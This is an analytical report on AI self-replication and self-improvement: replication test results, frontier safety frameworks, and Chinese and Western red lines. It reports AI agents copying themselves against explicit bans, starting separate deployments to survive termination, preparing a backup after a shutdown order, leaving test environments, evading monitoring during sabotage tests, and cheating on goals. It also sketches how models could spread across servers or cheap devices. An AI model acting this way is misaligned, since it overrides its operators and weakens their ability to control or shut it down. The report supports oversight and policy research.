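According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to above 60% for two models by summer 2025. The five best models of that period did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy on the computers they had obtained and to keep access to those computers.

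This seems odd given the Fudan results, where much weaker models managed the installation. The most likely explanation is that the British tasks were harder, but outsiders can't check because AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret.

A 60% average is also a poor guide to whether a model could complete the whole process, because it would have to get through every stage in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four stages and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously. It also cautions that even a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try.

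### Newer results, from 2026

More recent tests have combined the stages. In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, published an experiment in which agents had to break into another computer and set up a working replica there. Within twelve months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's frontier models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

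The testers made replication easy for the agents. The website Live in the Future points out that they explicitly told the agents to replicate, chose targets with flaws that a competent administrator would have fixed, and let the agents act without human review. The targets also had the processors needed to run a model. Because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are closed, their replicas must have run on another model or relied on the companies' servers. An Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters could copy its own weights, so its score of 33% may matter more for self-replication than the 81%.

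In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether AI models can replicate without a data centre, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They tested several models, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. On an isolated network of eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2 installed a working model on all eight in four out of five trials, and on seven in the fifth.

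It spread a different model with 8 billion parameters, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). By Fudan's standard this is not self-replication. The testers had also removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman therefore treat their figures as an upper bound. They also wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as quoted in Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026).

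Smaller models, with up to 30 billion parameters, could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expected models of this size to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate.

The two researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but it produced only one token every two and a half seconds. This weakens the argument that large models could not copy themselves without someone noticing the computing power they need. Replicators of this kind would take days to double in number, but they would have no central computer to switch off.

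### The Shanghai tests

The agents in most of these experiments were told to replicate, but researchers at Shanghai AI Lab tested agents without that instruction. In its July 2025 report, the lab put most of the 18 models it covered in the green zone for self-replication, which means a developer can release them with routine monitoring. It put several reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, in the yellow zone.

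Zhang and colleagues described the test in more detail that September. Each agent ran an online service and had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose and fell. It could add copies of itself to share the work, and three were enough. Zhang and colleagues ran ten trials per model and counted how often an agent went beyond what the task required.

They concluded that more than half of the agents had a "pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". This is too strong, because the test counted even a fourth copy on the operator's own cluster as overuse. It also fits poorly with the lab's July verdict that most models were in the green zone. But their comparison of two models is useful, because a test that recorded only successful copying would have given both the same score. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial, but the Qwen agent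 made too many copies every time and the Claude agent never did.

In February 2026, the lab added the termination test, in which an automated process kept shutting down parts of the agent's service. The process also removed any copies the agent added to the existing deployment, so the agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process was not targeting. Liu and colleagues call this an "escape", but the new deployment was in the same cluster, and setting it up was the correct solution to the task.

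The table gives percentages of trials for models that took both tests, all without extended reasoning where a model offers it as an option.

| Model | Country | Busy service: made a copy | Busy service: made too many | Termination: made a copy | Termination: made too many | Termination: set up a separate deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 100 | 10 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
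| Qwen3 32B | China | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | US | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | US | 100 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 40 |

Of the 21 model variants in the termination test, 14 never escaped. Five of the seven that did were closed American models, but no open-weight Western model escaped, while DeepSeek-V3 did in half its trials. The results therefore differ more between closed and open models than between countries. Since escaping was also the right answer, the closed models may simply have been better at the task.

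The two tests also rank the models differently. Claude Sonnet 4 went from never making too many copies to doing so in 90% of trials, while Qwen2.5 72B changed in the opposite direction. The lab's counting method may explain part of this, because in one published log from the termination test the Qwen agent requests nine copies, although its recorded total is zero. Even so, the results for DeepSeek-V3 and both Claude models changed so much between scenarios that it makes little sense to call any of them safe or unsafe based on just one.

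With ten trials, chance also matters. A model that makes too many copies in a quarter of trials would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of never doing so in ten. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning before acting reduced over-copying in Qwen3 32B from 100% to 80%, a difference of two trials.

A variation on the busy-service test bears most directly on a red line. Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use any more of the cluster's resources, which made any copying unauthorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made no copies, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 90% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4, an American model, still copied itself in all ten trials, and Qwen3 32B, a Chinese one, did so in nine. The researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting instructions by also telling them to keep the service fast. A person in that position might break the rule too, but a rule against replication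 is needed precisely for cases where copying would be useful.

We can infer little from any of this about the models people use today. The February 2026 report covers other risks in newer systems such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2, but every model in its table of replication results dates from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Did any model replicate outside a test?

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and China's Moonshot left their test environments in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The newspaper did not report that any of them had replicated itself.

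In November 2026 a pseudonymous developer said that an agent running on Google's Gemini 4 Neon had duplicated its setup on two servers after it received a farewell note, no task and access to an unused server. In a second test, by the developer's account, the agent was told by email to shut down and prepared a backup copy that never took over. EconoTimes' *Gemini 4 Neon Made Server Copies in Two Tests, Developer Says* (2026) adds that nobody had independently reproduced the first test, and that the developer called the second "an experiment, not research".

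If the account is accurate, it is the most striking case so far of an AI copying itself without being told to. The developer said the agent had won prize money, which is relevant to METR's requirement that a replicator support itself. But the copies held credentials for Google's model rather than the model itself, so Google could have stopped them all by cutting off access. The developer also said that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were among the models that stopped short when nobody directed them.

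### Which definitions do current models meet?

| Definition | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Fudan | Yes. At least 11 open-weight models have set up a running copy of themselves on a device they could access. |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Yes in laboratories, if an agent that works alone after receiving an order counts as unsupervised. |
| Beijing red line | Yes, unless supplying passkeys and scripts counts as human assistance. |
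| Global Call example | Probably, because a model that can copy itself on request can normally do so without authorisation too. |
| METR | No. Models can do several of the parts, but nobody has shown one earning money, buying computing power and sustaining its own copies over time. |
| TC260 scenario | No. Models have shown pieces of it, such as acquiring resources in tests, but not an attempt to take control from people. |

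The Chinese and Western models that researchers have tested fall on the same side of each red line. That should make a shared test easier to negotiate, since neither government could expect the test to single out the other's companies.

### What would a shared test have to measure?

The test would first have to check that a model copied its own weights and that the copy kept working after the original stopped. Outsiders can run this test on open-weight models. Only the developer has the weights of a closed model, so it would have to run the test in-house, with observers the other side trusted.

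Each model should then be given the same task under three sets of instructions. The first orders it to replicate, which measures ability. The second gives it a job in which replicating would help, which measures tendency. The third gives it the same job but explicitly bans replicating, which measures whether it obeys the ban. Between them, Fudan and Shanghai AI Lab have tried all three, but with different tasks and models.

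The targets would need ordinary security, since tests on undefended machines can establish only an upper bound. The testers should also record how long a copy survives and whether it can obtain what it needs to keep running, perhaps with simulated money. A single pass mark would leave out most of this information. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, instead grades models by levels of replication and persistence. Negotiators could put a yellow line at one level and a red line at a higher one without first agreeing on a single definition.

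Ten trials would be too few. If a model makes no copies of itself in ten trials, testers can be fairly confident only that it would copy itself less than about 26% of the time under those conditions. If it makes none in a hundred trials, that figure falls to about 3%.

How much to publish may be the hardest thing to settle. Pan and colleagues released their agent software so that others could repeat the work, while AISI withholds the details of its riskiest tasks to prevent misuse. A Chinese laboratory has little reason to accept a score from a British test it cannot inspect, but a fully public test could help criminals and would let developers train their models to pass it. The two sides would probably have to publish the scoring rules and exchange the tasks privately.

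## Why did Western companies drop replication from their frameworks?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind removed autonomous replication as a separate threshold, while OpenAI moved it to a list of dangers that need more research. Magic, a small American company that builds coding models, kept it. OpenAI said nobody had yet worked out clearly enough how replication would lead to severe harm. All three large companies still have thresholds for automated AI research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have them for hacking. These thresholds would probably catch a dangerous replicator inside the company that built it, but they offer much less protection once a model's weights are public.

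### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework consists mostly of conditional promises. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will take certain precautions before going further. To write one, a developer works out how AI could lead to a disaster and sets a threshold, which is the ability that would make the disaster possible. For replication, the threshold might be the ability to set up a working copy of itself on rented servers. Testers then measure how close each model is to the threshold, and if a model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back.

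The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, separates two decisions in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): whether a model has a dangerous ability, and whether it is safe enough to train further or release once safeguards are in place. A model can therefore have the dangerous ability and still be released, which the scientists' red lines would not allow.

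Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards, though the company's leaders can reject its advice. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

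Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The practice spread through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR.

The companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks but decided for themselves which risks to include. Meta's framework, for instance, covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Ministers at the same summit named autonomous replication as a possible source of severe risk, but a company could leave it out of its framework, or delete it later, without breaking its promise.

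### What happened to replication in each framework

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into safety levels. A model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself would reach the third level, and Anthropic defined "early signs" as an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks. This was easy to check, but a model that scored lower was by definition below the threshold, even if the testers had not tried hard enough. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level.

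In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with one for automated AI research. According to the notes to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), its testers had already swapped the original placeholder tasks for what they considered a better test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. That test measures how well a model works alone, and copying itself is only one thing such a model might do.

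The ninth version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. It has four thresholds, none of which concerns replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) in high-stakes settings.

Anthropic's thresholds in general also commit it to less than they did in 2023. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. So even if Anthropic restored the replication threshold, a model that reached it would not necessarily trigger a pause.

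Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. This was close to METR's definition. Google DeepMind removed the threshold from the second version, in February 2025. According to *Common Elements*, the third version, from September 2025, covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and misalignment. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions in that version to identify the threats that need the strictest precautions. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. These appear to be an extra level within domains it already covered, rather than a return of the replication threshold.

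OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from late 2023, included replication in a category called "model autonomy". In April 2025 OpenAI split that category into three. Self-improvement became one of the three dangers it tracks most closely, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The other two, "long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation", became research categories, as did nuclear and radiological weapons.

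OpenAI measures its tracked categories for every release that the framework covers, and promises to publish information about the results for major releases. For a research category, it promises only to study the threat, develop better tests and share summaries "where feasible". OpenAI says it could respond by making replication a tracked category again, but does not specify what a model would have to do to prompt this.

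Part of the idea has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The framework has three tiers for loss of control. One example of the top tier is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This closely resembles replication, but the tier as a whole describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. A less capable model that could copy itself across badly defended servers would not meet that description. OpenAI also calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement.

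| Company | Replication in its first framework | Replication in later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early signs would raise a model's safety level | No threshold of its own since October 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for acquiring resources and running copies | No threshold of its own since February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Part of "model autonomy" | Research category since April 2025 |
| Magic | One of four threats | Still one of four in December 2025 |

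OpenAI may change its position again. In August 2026 it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a way to codify its newer safeguards for training. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version of the framework up to 9 November, so replication was probably still a research category then.

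### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if its risk meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools available in 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

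OpenAI did not discuss the five criteria for replication individually, but it wrote that the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", which suggests that the problem was with the first three. The other two look easier to meet, because no AI system in 2021 could have kept itself running as METR described, and a large population of copies on other people's computers might be impossible to remove.

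The case for including replication is weakest on how it would lead to severe harm, because copying does not injure anybody by itself. To kill thousands of people, even a very large population of copies would have to do something else, such as attack a power grid or help make a pathogen. Copies that only sent spam and rented servers would be an expensive nuisance, but they would fall well below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. Copies that committed fraud might still reach California's lower bar of $1 billion in damage.

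The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change and called the argument about maturity "very clearly not true". He pointed to RepliBench, a set of British replication tests released that same week, which he thought showed that models were close to autonomous replication. RepliBench is good evidence that testers can measure the ability, but one can infer little from a model's score about how much damage its copies would do. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the research categories as a group seemed to be an improvement, but raised the concern that models might undermine their safeguards without anyone noticing.

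OpenAI applied its own standard somewhat unevenly. It tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI could have severe consequences that are "hard-to-predict", but the consequences of replication are hard to predict too. OpenAI may treat the two differently because it can observe self-improvement by watching how fast its own research goes, whereas it would have to imagine or simulate a population of rogue copies. Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that risks from autonomous behaviour were "entirely novel" and had no established methods of assessment.

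Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite differently, with an argument about thresholds in general. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but it concerns what to do when a model crosses a threshold, not whether replication should be one. The company is still interested in replication, since two of its researchers published their experiment on replication without a data centre three months after the July version took effect.

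### Would the other thresholds catch it first?

The best argument for dropping replication is that a dangerous replicator needs other abilities that companies already watch for. A model has to hack through a company's security to escape, deceive the people looking for it to stay free, and improve itself to become more dangerous. A company with good thresholds for hacking, misalignment and automated research should therefore notice the danger before a replication test becomes useful. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for misalignment and automated research but not for hacking.

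OpenAI wrote this assumption into its definition. A model falls into the replication category only if it can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, all "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". It is hard to think of a model that would qualify, because it would have to cause thousands of deaths or enormous losses without serious hacking, biological or chemical weapons, or self-improvement. The other thresholds apply first in nearly every case because any case they cover no longer counts as replication.

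OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is a more informative test. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for any work involving the model. A significant amount of that work stayed on hold until it met the new standard. OpenAI also encrypted saved versions of Astra and made the model pass alignment tests before its own staff could use it widely, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI took these steps without a replication threshold, though they are much the same precautions a company would want against a model trying to copy itself outside the company's systems.

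The timing is less reassuring. OpenAI had introduced some of the controls shortly before, after an incident involving the model-hosting site Hugging Face exposed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's training and testing environments. At that point, OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical level, and its monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The threshold did trigger strong safeguards, but the incident showed that OpenAI needed some of them earlier.

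OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade one of these safeguards, the company's internal monitoring, when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A replication threshold would not have solved that problem, but a replication test might have shown what Astra could do after evading the monitoring.

A second difficulty is that models can copy themselves long before they gain the other abilities. In the Fudan tests, a model with 14 billion parameters set up a running copy of itself, and nobody would expect that model to come near a Critical hacking threshold. A model can therefore replicate, which the Beijing red line forbids, before it reaches the other thresholds. It would probably still reach them before it could cause thousands of deaths, since running a weak model in a thousand places does not make it an expert hacker. But a thousand copies can try more targets than one can, so a threshold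 based on what a single model does may be a little too high for a model that can multiply.

When a model reaches a biological weapons threshold, the company trains it to refuse certain questions and watches for users who ask them. These safeguards would not prevent the model from copying itself. Securing the model's weights would help, but only if the company keeps them private.

This is why the argument is strongest for the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer of open-weight models would have to test for replication before release, because it cannot monitor or recall the copies afterwards. Yet Meta, the best-known American company to have published such models, has no threshold for autonomy in its framework.

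A company could close most of these gaps without restoring the old threshold. It could run a replication test on every major model, publish the results, and set a score at which it would examine its other safeguards more closely. That would amount to a yellow line. OpenAI's research category includes neither a regular test nor such a score.

### How Shanghai classifies the same danger

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, three months after OpenAI demoted replication. To describe a risk, they look at where a system is running, who or what poses the threat, and which ability makes the harm possible. In the July 2025 report that applies the framework to real models, Shanghai AI Lab assesses seven areas:

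- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

A model in the green zone needs only routine monitoring. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Past the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk. This red line is conditional too, and in practice resembles OpenAI's Critical level more than the Beijing statement's flat prohibition. The lab's February 2026 update added the termination test and kept self-replication as a separate subject.

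The Chinese and Western labels do not match well. The Shanghai lab's risk area called "uncontrolled AI research and development" sounds like the Western thresholds for automated research, but the lab describes it as a model that appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Google DeepMind would call that misalignment. A negotiator who compared only the headings would mistake some differences in wording for disagreements and overlook some real disagreements.

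The framework does not appear to bind any Chinese developer. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have no authority over companies, and the report included Alibaba and DeepSeek models only as test subjects. The lab could follow the framework for its own models, but if it put an Alibaba model in the red zone, Alibaba could release the model anyway. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was among the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments, but none of the twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025 was Chinese.

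The Western frameworks cover replication in less detail but have more legal force. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, under which the state can fine a company for breaking its own published framework. Because a regulator can enforce it, even a vague tier may restrain a company more than a clear red line the company never adopted.

### Is the disagreement about danger?

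The difference between the Chinese and Western frameworks is mostly about classification. Neither side thinks the copying shown so far is a catastrophe. Shanghai AI Lab put most models in the green zone for self-replication and none in the red. OpenAI still says replication could contribute to severe harm. Both would let a developer continue once it had dealt with the risk.

Shanghai AI Lab will measure an ability before anyone can explain exactly how it would kill people, while OpenAI made that explanation a condition of close tracking. OpenAI's rule keeps its framework short and its testers focused on better-understood dangers. I don't think this is unreasonable for a company with limited staff, but the rule is a poor fit for replication, where early evidence is easy to collect and the harm might be impossible to undo.

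## Is self-improving AI a shared red line?

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 agreed that no AI system should be able to "improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. Neither China nor any Western government has made this a rule, and the best-known American developers are openly trying to automate AI research. China and the West may still agree on the narrower principle that people should decide when to build the next system. But AI now does so much of the work leading up to that decision that it's becoming hard to say how meaningful a person's approval is.

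### The feared feedback loop

The loop starts when a developer gives AI agents some of the ordinary work of building its next model, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The agents find better training methods, which the developer uses to train a more capable model. That model does the research faster, so the next one arrives sooner.

Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. If every improvement takes the same amount of work, the next one arrives in half the time and the one after that in a quarter. But if each improvement takes twice as much work as the one before, improvements keep arriving at the same pace.

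People may also slow the loop down. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an early example at the company, where engineers produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck. The obvious way to clear that bottleneck is to let AI review the code too, but that removes a check on the loop.

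Apart from speed, Anthropic fears that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. The most capable systems would also exist inside a company, possibly for months, before anyone outside knew about them.

### Why a literal ban would cover ordinary software work

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Some of that code presumably helps train the next Claude, so in a loose sense Claude already improves itself. This does not obviously cross the Beijing line, because people choose the goals and approve the changes. But IDAIS worded the line as a ban on the ability to self-improve, and that ability is growing.

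Anthropic measures part of AI self-improvement whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Still, a model that does this without help can improve an AI system, though a small one and not itself.

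An agent's behaviour can also change without any new training of the model's weights. Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Lab studied what they call "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe habits from its stored memories or from tools it has made. A red line limited to training would not cover an agent that built itself a powerful set of hacking tools, but extending it to every such change would forbid an assistant from remembering which file format its user prefers.

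Requiring human approval doesn't solve the problem by itself. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude now reads proposed changes before they go into the codebase. The company calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But if one AI system writes a change and another checks it, a tired engineer can meet the requirement by clicking "approve" without understanding the change.

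### A joint proposal for minimum safeguards

Chinese and Western researchers addressed this problem together in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025). They observed that the criteria for "meaningful human approval" were still unclear and few people had analysed how automated AI research might cause harm. Their version of the Beijing line covers a system that improves "itself or other AI systems", and those other systems would include the small models in Anthropic's speed test.

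The paper recommends four safeguards:

- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even once those processes are automated.
- They should be able to detect AI agents inside the company that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
- They should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from automated research.
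- They should protect their critical AI software from theft, including by their own AI agents, if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes likely.

Together, the safeguards do more to define approval than the Beijing statement did. People can't meaningfully approve a model if they don't understand how it was trained, and approval means little if agents can start training runs unnoticed.

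The paper also sets two thresholds. Threshold One concerns dependence on AI agents, and a developer passes it if losing its agents would hurt as badly as laying off human researchers. Threshold Two concerns rapid autonomous improvement, judged over one year and with no more than a 100-fold increase in computing power. The limit on computing power matters because almost any system might reach dangerous capabilities given unlimited time and hardware.

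Under the proposal, developers should adopt the safeguards once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate their work, but they would not have to stop after passing either threshold. The thresholds are therefore closer to yellow lines than to red ones. This makes the proposal easier to accept for companies that already automate much of their research. But a developer could follow all four recommendations and still build a system that improves itself. The Beijing signatories wanted to rule out self-improvement without human approval and assistance.

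### Have developers passed Threshold One?

Anthropic and OpenAI have probably reached the point where losing AI would be comparable to losing half their staff. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. A researcher with that gain would lose three-quarters of their output without AI, so losing it would be roughly like laying off three in four researchers. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, and people tend to overestimate such gains, but even a doubling would mean that losing AI cut output in half.

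The comparison holds even though output is not the same as progress. Researchers also have to wait for computers to run their experiments, but a shortage of computing power would reduce the effect of layoffs too.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents at the company were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. But as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a workday to the total.

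The agents also need a lot of supervision. Over the six months before OpenAI published its figures, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

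None of this rules out Threshold One, because a company can depend heavily on tools that often fail. A better test would be to take agents away from some research teams for a month and compare their progress with that of teams that kept them. Surveys and usage figures are weaker evidence, and they come from companies that sell the agents.

Threshold Two looks further away. At both companies, people still choose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a separate Claude judged that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Still, the threshold may not be very far away. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put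 the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### Chinese warnings

The most notable Chinese warning about self-improvement came from Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, Zheng warned about AI in charge of its own training and said that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement. He also argued that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary strategic advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight.

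His warning is evidence that someone with access to China's leaders takes the feedback loop seriously, but it doesn't show that he told them so. The warning filled one slide of a public talk, and his briefing to the Politburo that April was private. He did not propose a ban, and neither did a later article in the Party journal Qiushi that raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

Yi Zeng has gone further. MIRI records that he signed a call to pause giant AI experiments and said, on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders, that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough and no practical way to do it. His concern there was superintelligence built by any method, not self-improvement in particular.

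Shanghai AI Lab has a risk category called "uncontrolled AI R&D", but its tests don't measure how much AI could speed up research. The lab's February 2026 tests covered deceptive models, misevolution and the behaviour of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Liu and colleagues found that agents kept cheating on their goals and reusing unsafe tools at "non-negligible levels", and that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Spending time on Moltbook did not seem to make agents less safe.

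A model could do well in all these tests and still drive the feedback loop. Even if it made research ten times faster, the Shanghai lab would have little reason to worry about it under this heading as long as it acted in line with its developer's aims and kept behaving well. American companies, by contrast, have mostly set their thresholds by how much research a model can do.

### Western thresholds and bills

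OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist or lets the company sustain progress at about five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar threshold, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate progress.

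These thresholds are useful because a company can compare them with its own experience. But sustained acceleration is a late sign, since by the time a company has measured it for several months, the self-improvement loop has been running for that long. The thresholds also call for stronger precautions rather than an end to the research.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who tried to get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate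 death penalty".

The summary doesn't mention self-improvement. The bill would ban a superintelligence that people built entirely by hand, but its permanent ban would not cover a self-improving system still well below human level. A temporary pause on advanced AI development would cover some such systems, but only until a new federal regulator had rules in place. The definition is also very broad, because today's best models already match people at many cognitive tasks. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise current AI. It also reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would be closer to the second half of the Beijing line.

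The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence likewise targets superintelligence rather than the self-improvement that might produce it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. It calls for a moratorium on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with scientific and public support. People who fear self-improving AI have good reason to want this, but a developer could comply while fully automating its research, provided it stopped before reaching superintelligence. The developer would have to know where that point was, which is hard if its AI is improving quickly.

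A third American approach is only to monitor self-improving AI. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in the House of Representatives. According to Whitesides's office, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, federal evaluators would test whether frontier models can do AI research on their own. Evaluators could also ask companies that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review. Deciding whether a company has passed Threshold One would require much the same figures.

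### What developers are trying to build

OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions, the part of the job that people still do.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement. It still defends working towards self-improvement, arguing that an automated researcher could also work on safety and that people would supervise it.

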